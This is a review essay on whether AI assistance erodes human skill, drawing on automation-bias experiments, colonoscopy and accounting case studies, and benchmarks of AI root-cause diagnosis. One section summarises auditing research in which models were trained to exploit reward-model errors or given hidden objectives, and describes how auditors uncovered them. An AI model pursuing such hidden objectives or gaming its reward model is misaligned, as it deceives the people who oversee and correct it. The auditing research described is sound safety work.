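In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles and varied the price of asking an AI for help. People asked more often when help was cheaper. After the help was removed, those who had asked for it did worse than those who had not. The price was set at random, but people chose whether to ask, so part of this difference may reflect who chose to ask. Wu and colleagues estimated each person's starting ability separately and still found that people who did more of their own reasoning improved more.

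Other experiments found no clear loss of skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI help and 100 played without it. Those with help finished with an average of 27.26 discs out of 64, compared with 21.52 for the others. In later rounds without help, there was no reliable difference between the groups, so using the AI had neither clearly harmed nor clearly improved players' own skill.

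People learn more from AI designed to teach than from AI that simply gives answers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Unrestricted AI improved students' practice work but lowered their scores when they later worked without it, while a tutor that guided them largely removed the harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback that made them less likely to ask an AI for answers scored close to the group without AI on the final test, but no better. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a clearer success, a 2025 randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed an active-learning class. However, that trial compared two ways of teaching, while the job of an analysis agent on call during an outage is to get the system working again.

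A manager could easily miss any loss of skill. Wu and colleagues found that people's scores with AI led to overestimates of how they would do without it. In the board game, players who did better with AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.307). *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, makes the related point that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work and differ in the skill they have acquired. A company that judges its investigators by the reports they write with an agent therefore cannot tell which of them could investigate without one.

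### When the AI is wrong

James Bono of Microsoft ran the experiment on automation bias that comes closest to incident work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts judged whether emails reported by Microsoft employees were malicious. A group of 56 analysts saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdicts and reasoning, 52 worked without AI, and 59 had a queue that the agent had sorted without their knowledge. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue of 25 included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless, with a plausible explanation.

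Analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught this attack 54 percent of the time (d = 0.54 for this kind of error), compared with 83 percent for analysts without AI. The estimate is rough because each analyst saw only one such email.

Verdicts of "malicious" had no such effect. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email as malicious, analysts with and without AI made the same mistake about equally often (54 and 48 percent, a difference that could be chance). Analysts with the agent also spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails. They apparently looked further when the agent called an email malicious and moved on when it called one harmless. Incident investigators might likewise move on from causes that an analysis agent has ruled out, so Allspaw's question about what the AI dismissed is worth asking.

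The analysts had reason to trust the agent's all-clears, because Bono had told them that 95 percent were correct. Analysts with AI correctly passed 86 percent of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 65 percent for analysts without it. Each queue had 19 of these emails, so on average an analyst with AI raised about four fewer false alarms but missed 0.3 more attacks. Bono's scoring gave four points for a caught attack and one for a correctly passed email, so trusting the agent raised an analyst's score. The same trust would be a mistake in an incident investigation if one missed cause did far more damage than four false alarms.

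Bono concludes that people add little by reviewing emails the agent has judged harmless, and that the agent should close those cases itself. With that arrangement, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But no person would then review the attacks the agent missed.

Doctors also defer to wrong answers, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they were free to consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for physicians who received error-free recommendations.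 The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Both groups had AI, so the trial does not show how the physicians would have done without it.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

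People can also reject a wrong AI answer without finding the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions an AI was unsure about. They adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. A reviewer who rejects an agent's wrong diagnosis may likewise prevent a false conclusion but still not know what caused the incident.

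What people see of an AI's work can affect how accurately they judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with several kinds of AI help. Showing them the evidence the AI had found, without its judgement, was the only kind that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on claims the AI had judged correctly. On claims it had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0 percent instead of 61.5, which is no real change.

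*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied rulings against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. Legal reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its bad advice. They had to check one legal requirement at a time, which is probably easier than judging a single long account of why something failed.

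### Tests of investigators themselves

No published experiment appears to have taken people who investigate AI-caused incidents, given a random half of them an analysis agent for some months, and then tested everyone without it. The nearest studies of investigators address different questions. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) watched six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency use a tool that ranks past crimes by how likely they are to share an offender. Over 16 sessions with real cases, the analysts used the predictions selectively and often checked them against records of the offenders' behaviour. This is encouraging, but every ranked list contained at least one truly linked crime, so the study could not show whether analysts would notice if the tool had missed a whole series. It also did not compare them with analysts working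 unaided.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study by Kramer and colleagues involving 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors, while summaries that analysts wrote with AI could save effort and were easier to read. These findings support keeping people involved, but they do not show whether those people would lose skill over time.

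The experiments with programmers, students and doctors differ from an investigation in ways that could make them overstate or understate the loss of skill. Most lasted an hour or two, and with longer use the loss might deepen, or people might learn when to distrust the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes one study that ran for weeks, in which people's accuracy declined on new items tested just after they used AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is more sceptical about deskilling. It describes the field evidence as one contested study of colonoscopy, the example of aviation and some small or correlational findings, and contrasts these with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points against deskilling.

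The tasks were also much simpler. Each email, mammogram or puzzle had a right answer that the experimenters knew, and all the evidence was available. An incident may have five contributing causes and missing logs, which should make a wrong diagnosis harder to catch. But a formal investigation takes months and several people can argue over the findings, whereas Bono's analysts spent about a minute on each email.

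A proper test would need more investigators than most organisations have. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, it would need about 30 investigators in each group, or about 115 in each group if the effect were half that size.

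## Workplace studies of skill loss

Few hospitals or companies test what their staff can still do by themselves after months or years of automation. Some have run such a test by accident, because they used a machine only on certain days or stopped using it. The people in these studies were doing their own jobs, so the results are more realistic than those of an hour-long experiment, but the researchers could not control what else changed.

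### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

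Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

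Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so they were probably missing mainly the less dangerous ones.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 percent (186 of 734), no better than the doctors had achieved without AI in the earlier months. In the later months alone, AI appeared to help, because the rate was 3 points higher with it than without it, although that gap could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that randomised trials have exaggerated the benefits of this software, because the doctors in those trials may have become worse at working without it.

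The 25.3 percent detection rate with AI also casts some doubt on the deskilling explanation. If nothing else had changed, software that points out growths should have raised the rate above 28.4 percent. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive on AI days too. But a change in the patients could have lowered both rates without any loss of skill.

The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies of the kind in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. This is uncertain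 because the centres had stopped doing screening examinations, so their total workload may not have risen.

Differences between the patients are a more serious problem. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over but in only 14.8 percent of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found 31 percent lower odds of detection after AI arrived. But they divided patients into only two age groups, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the adjustment probably did not remove the full effect of the differences between the groups. Zhou also notes that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long a doctor spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can tell whether the doctors were searching less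 well or just faster.

The fall also varied widely between centres. The two highest starting rates, 39.7 and 29.4 percent, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points, while the other two fell by about 4 points and 1 point. Shazia Siddique concludes in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that the best performers may be at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possible explanation, regression to the mean. An unusually high rate in one three-month period is probably partly due to chance, so it will tend to fall in the next period whatever the centre does.

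If the effect is real, it may reflect changed habits rather than lost skill. Osmani raises this possibility, asking whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Some evidence supports it. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes over less of the image when they had AI. They may have been waiting for the software to mark growths instead of searching for them.

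In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and give more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular work with it off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needs rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

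### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial has since followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was completely removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not need a laboratory to confirm what the growth was.

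| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The two studies share an author, Yuichi Mori.

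The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a change in detection rate anywhere from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Their detection rate had not improved with AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors each performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group also gained well over a year of ordinary experience during the trial, which could hide a small loss of skill.

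A Japanese study makes the "temporary" explanation less convincing, because its doctors were also still using AI in some examinations while doing others without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may get better over three years anyway, which could conceal some harm from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

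Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors in the Japanese study also found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so the difference more likely came from the patients. The concern is also worth testing in incident work, where an analysis agent that flags every minor anomaly could draw an investigator's attention away from the important one.

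*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of new endoscopists, one trained with AI and the other trained conventionally. The AI-trained group later did better on measures of quality, but the study included only six doctors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* still treats the Polish study as the only direct evidence on how using AI affects clinicians' skills afterwards. With the later studies included, the evidence is against a large and lasting loss of the ability to spot growths. Clinicians' attention may still lapse during periods of regular AI use.

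### The accounting firm

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of a lasting loss of skill. It describes an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees in northern Europe, under the pseudonym AccComp. Some of the employees keep track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. These assets lose value each year, but tax rules and accounting rules treat the decline differently. If an accountant lets the differences build up for several years, discrepancies become hard to trace to their source.

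In 2008 the firm bought software for this work. Accountants entered each asset's price and chose a depreciation method, and the software did the calculations and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. It worked extremely well, and questions from the tax office, which had been routine, almost stopped.

The accountants gradually stopped following what the software did. It could display the reasoning behind its calculations, but they rarely looked. The firm appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others about rule changes, but one of the others, whom the researchers call Amy, recalled often tuning out. The accountants sent reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office had a question, another accountant, Mary, copied the software's suggested answer into the reply.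 Amy said she had had "no worries whatsoever" about relying on the software.

In 2015 managers wanted a single accounting system for the whole company, and the one they chose had no special functions for fixed assets. They had not realised how much the accountants depended on the old software after seven years of using it. The accountants now had to do much of the work in spreadsheets and found that they no longer knew how. The colleague who had kept up with the rules disliked the decision and soon left, and the others had to relearn the task by doing it.

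Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a circle. People hand a task to software because it is laborious. Because the software is reliable, they stop paying attention, and their skill fades. The task would then be even harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software. The circle continues as long as the software works. The case includes both deskilling and failure to acquire skill. Sue, who had 15 years at the firm, forgot things she had once known, while Amy and Mary, who had joined at about the time the software arrived, had never learned the finer points.

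This evidence consists of people's recollections. The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, beginning in 2016, and had no test of the accountants' skills from before the software. They were studying automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling. That makes the account more believable, because people do not usually volunteer that they have lost skills their jobs require. But the researchers then concentrated on this firm because the loss had already happened, so the case can't show how often such losses occur. It also doesn't show that buying the software was a mistake. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the firm's accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks the team was caught off guard because it had become complacent. The seven years of saved work may well have been worth the difficult period of relearning.

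The firm had an explanation of each result, a trained specialist and a person responsible for checking, all safeguards that a company might choose for an analysis agent. None of them preserved the skill, because the accountants had no practical reason to use them.

### Engineers who debug with AI

Software engineers' work is closer to incident investigation, but most of the evidence on them concerns what they believe about their own skills. In August 2025, Anthropic studied how its staff used its AI model, Claude. It surveyed 132 engineers, interviewed 53 people and found concern about losing skills, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025).

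Most of the staff used Claude frequently but said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work to it. They supervised the rest, especially when mistakes would be serious. Engineers tended to delegate work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring. That should keep them in practice on harder problems, but it also removes the easy ones that juniors learn from. Debugging was the most common use, at 55 percent, according to Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*. It is also the skill that incident investigators most need, and the one in which Shen and Tamkin's AI users had fallen furthest behind.

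Second Brain's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* describes the engineers' position as a "supervision paradox", which applies Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who build the automation.

Neither the survey nor the interviews measured whether anyone had lost a skill. Engineers reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, but Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked them to estimate the earlier figure from memory. It also asked for their names, and some people may hesitate to tell their employer that they can no longer debug. Anthropic also analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding tool, which record what engineers asked Claude to do but not what they could have done alone. To find that out, the company would have had to ask them to diagnose a fault without Claude.

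Self-reports could be wrong in either direction. The accountants felt no concern while they were losing their skills, but engineers who notice they have become slower at something may worry about a loss that a week of practice would repair. Anthropic's staff are also unusual because they work for the company that makes the tool, and they have better access to it and more reason to use it than most engineers. The survey is from August 2025, so engineers probably delegate more to today's models than these answers suggest.

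*AI Agents for Incident Investigation* (Budichenko, 2026) gives a practitioner's view of on-call work, in which engineers respond to system failures. Budichenko, a software engineer with 11 years of experience who also founded an AI company, says that agents can shorten an investigation by collecting background information, connecting signals from different systems and suggesting repairs, but that they sometimes give bad advice or waste the engineer's time. Engineers therefore still have to recognise bad advice under pressure, the ability Long and Allspaw were worried about. These are the opinions of experienced people who learned to investigate before such agents existed, so they don't show whether an engineer who has always had an agent would recognise the same mistakes.

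### From polyps to incidents

The laboratory experiments could show that AI caused a difference in performance because the researchers decided who used it. The workplace studies show what happens in an organisation over a longer period. They include events that an hour-long experiment could not have shown, such as a firm losing its only remaining expert, or managers removing software without knowing that their staff depended on it.

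The results of the two kinds of study differ most for newcomers. Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less when they had an AI assistant, but the less experienced Norwegian doctors did not get worse after using AI, and the doctors in Orzeszko's study who trained with it seem to have benefited. This may be because the AI did different things. The programmers could ask for a complete solution instead of working through the problem. The endoscopists still had to steer the camera, look at what the software had marked and decide whether it was a growth, so they may have learned from each mark. Engineers might likewise learn from an analysis agent that highlights suspicious log entries for them to interpret, but probably not from one that delivers a finished diagnosis.

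Spotting a polyp is also a much narrower skill than explaining a failure. The endoscopist knows what to look for, and it is visible on the screen if the camera passes over it. A laboratory can later confirm what the growth was. The nearest equivalent in an investigation is reading logs for suspicious entries, which is part of forensics. If the Polish result is real, engineers used to an agent's highlights may search less thoroughly when the agent is unavailable, though the Norwegian result suggests that they would recover.

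Root-cause analysis is more like the accountants' work than like polyp detection. To trace a discrepancy back through years of depreciation, the accountants had to understand how the figures depended on one another, and they had lost that understanding. Similarly, almost all of Casner's airline pilots noticed false instrument readings, but many could not work out which instrument was wrong. Studies of polyp detection could therefore miss the kind of skill loss that matters most for finding causes.

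The accountants could relearn their task from tax law and their own spreadsheets. An engineer whose agents have written and rewritten a system may have no such reference, and may have to learn how the system works while it is failing.

Companies would also find it hard to detect such a loss in their own investigators. Colonoscopy has a standard measure of performance and a steady supply of similar cases. A company with 42 incidents a month would need almost three years to collect as many cases as the 1,443 unaided colonoscopies in the Polish study, and its engineers would have to investigate each one without AI.

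## Tests of how well AI finds the cause of a failure

The earlier calculation of accepted errors used invented values for p, the accuracy of an AI's diagnosis. Researchers estimate real values with benchmarks, which are sets of failures with known causes. They give an AI the evidence from each failure and compare its answer with the known cause. Most benchmarks cover failures of ordinary cloud software, which the AI investigates but did not cause. A few cover failures in teams of AI agents or faults inside a model, which are closer to AI-caused incidents.

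### How a root-cause benchmark works

A large website may consist of hundreds of small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. When one service fails, those that depend on it fail too, so the error messages often come from services other than the faulty one. To build a benchmark, researchers usually run a copy of such a site, break one part on purpose and save the telemetry, which includes log messages, traces of which service called which, and measurements such as processor load.

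OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 failures with 68 gigabytes of telemetry, asks an AI to identify up to three things: the component that failed, the reason, and the time the failure began. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) explains that a time counts as correct if it is within 60 seconds of the true one. A case counts as fully solved only if every requested answer is right. An AI that identifies the right database and time, but says the database ran out of memory when its processor was overloaded, gets partial credit.

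*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how several diagnostic systems handled one fault. In an online shop, the cart service sends requests to the inventory service to check whether products are in stock. A setting in Kubernetes, the software that runs the shop's programs, determines which running copies of a program receive requests meant for inventory. The setting matched none of them, so cart could no longer reach inventory, and customers saw errors from the cart. Inventory reported no errors because it was no longer receiving requests.

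One AI agent could search the telemetry freely with database queries. It counted the failed calls and found them in cart. It then searched the logs for error messages and found 1,291 lines about refused connections from cart to inventory. It looked at inventory's traffic, which had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to 109 in the first 30 seconds of the fault and then to none. After 31 queries, it correctly named inventory as the cause.

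Two AI systems that followed procedures fixed in advance named cart as the cause. One procedure did not include reading the logs. The other followed the chain of calls and examined the calls each service received, so it could not detect a service that had stopped receiving any. Two statistical methods also missed the clue, a collapse in inventory's request count, because they looked for measurements that rose. They ranked that count second to last among 373 measurements.

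A system could earn full marks on this case just by putting "inventory" first, without mentioning the Kubernetes setting that an engineer would have to repair.

### Scores on cloud failures

Bi and colleagues tested these systems on RCAtlas, their collection of 90 cases from eight public datasets. In the most accurate run, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol worked inside Codex, the company's coding agent, and named a correct component first in 88.9 percent of cases. It took an average of 277 seconds and cost about 26 cents per case. The same model with database queries took 45 seconds and scored 85.6 percent. Random guessing would have scored 5.5 percent.

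Scores were much lower not long ago. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites the original OpenRCA study, in which the best model solved about 11 percent of the failures. In August, *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported that general coding agents with no special preparation could solve about 46 percent.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to name | Best result |
|---|---|---|
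| OpenRCA, original study | Component, reason and time, as each question asks | About 11% |
| OpenRCA, August 2026 | The same | 46.1% |
| ITBench-AA, mid-2026 | The root cause, with a penalty for extra names | 47% |
| RCAtlas, October 2026 | The faulty component | 88.9% |

The RCAtlas score is higher partly because the models are newer, but also because the task is easier. If an AI gets the component, the reason and the time right in 80 percent of cases each, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right in only 51 percent of cases. A company may need only the component to decide which program to restart, but an accident report must also give the reason.

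The same model can also give different answers to the same case. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, scored 62, 69 and 76 percent in three runs of Codex on the same 90 cases. It solved about a third of the cases in some runs but not in others. For the stronger Sol model, that share was 7 to 8 percent. Investigators can run an agent several times and distrust a diagnosis that changes. However, repetition would not expose an error that the model makes every time, and Luna's agents failed on 14 to 16 percent of cases in all three runs.

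Bi and colleagues did not give the 90 cases to engineers, so their results show that AI has become good at this task, but not whether it is better than the people who would otherwise do it. AI is almost certainly faster. Huang and colleagues write that an on-call engineer can take tens of minutes to locate the fault in one incident.

### Failures in teams of AI agents

A task shared by several AI agents can fail even when every program runs as designed. For example, one agent may misread a web page and another may accept the wrong figure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 teams of agents in a dataset called Who&When. An AI being tested has to read a log and name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive error.

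Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by asking what would have happened without it. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the mistaken action of agent i at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it the same, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ′. The mistake was decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

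This rule is convenient for scoring, but it doesn't always identify what most needs repair. Suppose a search agent copies a price from the wrong year and a checking agent approves it. Correcting either error would have made the result correct, so both are decisive, but the benchmark accepts only the search agent as the right answer. The company might reasonably prefer to fix the checking agent, because its only job was to catch such mistakes.

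The best method identified the agent at fault in 53.5 percent of cases, but the best score for identifying the step at fault was 14.2 percent. On logs from Magentic-One, a carefully designed team of five agents, the best step score was 8.77 percent. These results are from 2025, with models such as OpenAI's o1, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. The difference between the agent and step scores still matters because a reviewer who knows only which agent was at fault may have to read its whole log to check the diagnosis, instead of going straight to the step.

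People also found the task hard. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels and sometimes disagreed about these until they discussed them. Some of the "known" causes are therefore opinions the three experts agreed on, and an AI that gives a different answer may occasionally be right.

### Faults inside a model

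Researchers can also plant a fault in a model's weights. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that grades its answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about such errors, including supposedly higher scores for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents.

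Four teams of researchers then tried to discover what was wrong with the model, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

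This is good evidence that people can sometimes diagnose a fault that no one can read directly from the weights. But the training data contained documents that described the fault in plain English. An accidental fault, such as GPT-4o's flattery, would probably leave less obvious traces.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty. Some tools that revealed useful evidence when researchers tested them separately did not help an AI investigator reach the right answer. Better tools may therefore improve AI diagnosis less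 than separate tests of them suggest.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

An AI can also name the right cause by luck. OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to OpenRCA, checks the steps from cause to symptom as well as the final answer. According to *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for failures in data systems, OpenRCA 2.0 found that the evidence did not support a large share of the correct answers. *DataTrace* also cites AgentLens, a study of coding agents whose repairs passed their tests. Depending on the model, 0.5 to 23.2 percent of those runs reached the repair through chaotic or unverified steps.

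A right answer reached by accident may be good enough to get a website running again, but it is a serious fault in an accident report, because other companies may copy a remedy based on wrong reasoning. Lucky answers also make an agent's record misleading, since luck on familiar failures will not help with a new one. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) therefore graded the reasoning of six models as well as their answers. They listed 16 common reasoning failures and looked for those that predict whether the final answer is right, though they relied on a language model to label the failures.

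Huang and colleagues describe a wrong diagnosis that would have been easy to believe. An agent investigating a delay in a telecom system at about 02:15 found the right period but blamed the delay on network errors at one machine, because the error count there had jumped more than any other measurement. That count was always erratic under heavy load. The real cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose reading had changed less in absolute terms but had started from almost zero.

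An engineer at a large cloud company made much the same mistake as the agent by choosing the most striking change as the cause. When a service slowed down on 15 June, the engineer saw that active database sessions had dropped from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. The error was exposed half an hour later, when a colleague reported that repairing the database had not helped. The actual cause was a container (a packaged program with its own share of the machine) whose processor use had risen from 1.6 to 98 percent.

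A wrong explanation can also cite genuine evidence. Gopal and Krishnan gave an AI agent the correct answers to cases that another system had failed, and asked it to find evidence leading to each answer. They wanted to know whether each failure came from poor reasoning or missing evidence. Two engineers agreed with the agent's classifications. But Gopal and Krishnan warn that a model that already has the answer can build a chain of evidence that the data alone would not have singled out. An analysis agent that settles too early on a wrong answer could do the same using only real log entries.

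It is unclear how often engineers would notice an unsound explanation. In the slides *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko, a practitioner, warns that models sound confident whether or not they are right and that people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions", but gives no evidence for the second claim. No controlled study appears to have tested whether engineers can tell sound root-cause explanations from unsound ones. The nearest evidence is discouraging. The security analysts in Bono's study could read the agent's reasoning, but still often accepted its conclusion when it wrongly gave the all-clear.

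For some faults, a reviewer can test the explanation by trying the repair it suggests, rather than judging it by its style. In the online shop, an engineer could correct the Kubernetes setting and see whether orders go through. If the agent had only blamed "inventory", the engineer might restart the inventory program, see no improvement, and wrongly conclude that the agent had named the wrong service. A useful diagnosis therefore has to be specific enough to suggest a repair.

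### Technical skill and judgement

Two METR findings seem to conflict. In May 2026, METR reported that agents showed worse judgement than human experts. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

Models had improved in the meantime, but that is only part of the explanation, because the November work also found that the models' judgement was weak. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

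The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and successful attempts become more likely. This works well for code because a computer can run it and check immediately whether it passes. It works less well for choosing a research question, because people may disagree about the choice or need months to find out whether it was good. An agent can also test and correct its own code as it works, but it has no comparable test for an opinion.

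An incident investigation involves both finding the fault and making judgments about evidence and responsibility. An agent may be better than an engineer at finding which of 300 services failed, yet worse at deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to stop looking or whether a manager should have foreseen the failure. Better scores on finding faults are weak evidence about how well an agent makes these judgments.

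Root-cause benchmarks mostly don't test judgement, and some discourage it. Results published by Hugging Face for ITBench-AA, a benchmark of computing incidents, show that an AI loses points for naming contributing components beyond the expected root cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per case and scored 30 percent, while the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37 percent. An answer can even lose points for naming the controller of the tool that planted the fault, although that controller did cause it. The penalty stops an AI from listing every component to make sure it includes the right one. But if Allspaw is right that outages happen only when several causes combine, the penalty also rewards single-cause answers, which investigators should distrust.

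### Planted faults and unprecedented incidents

Planted faults are easier to diagnose than many real incidents because the researchers supply information that investigators may otherwise have to find themselves. OpenRCA's questions include the 30-minute period in which the failure occurred. RCAtlas provides the period of the failure, an earlier period when the system was healthy, and a list of every component that could be responsible.

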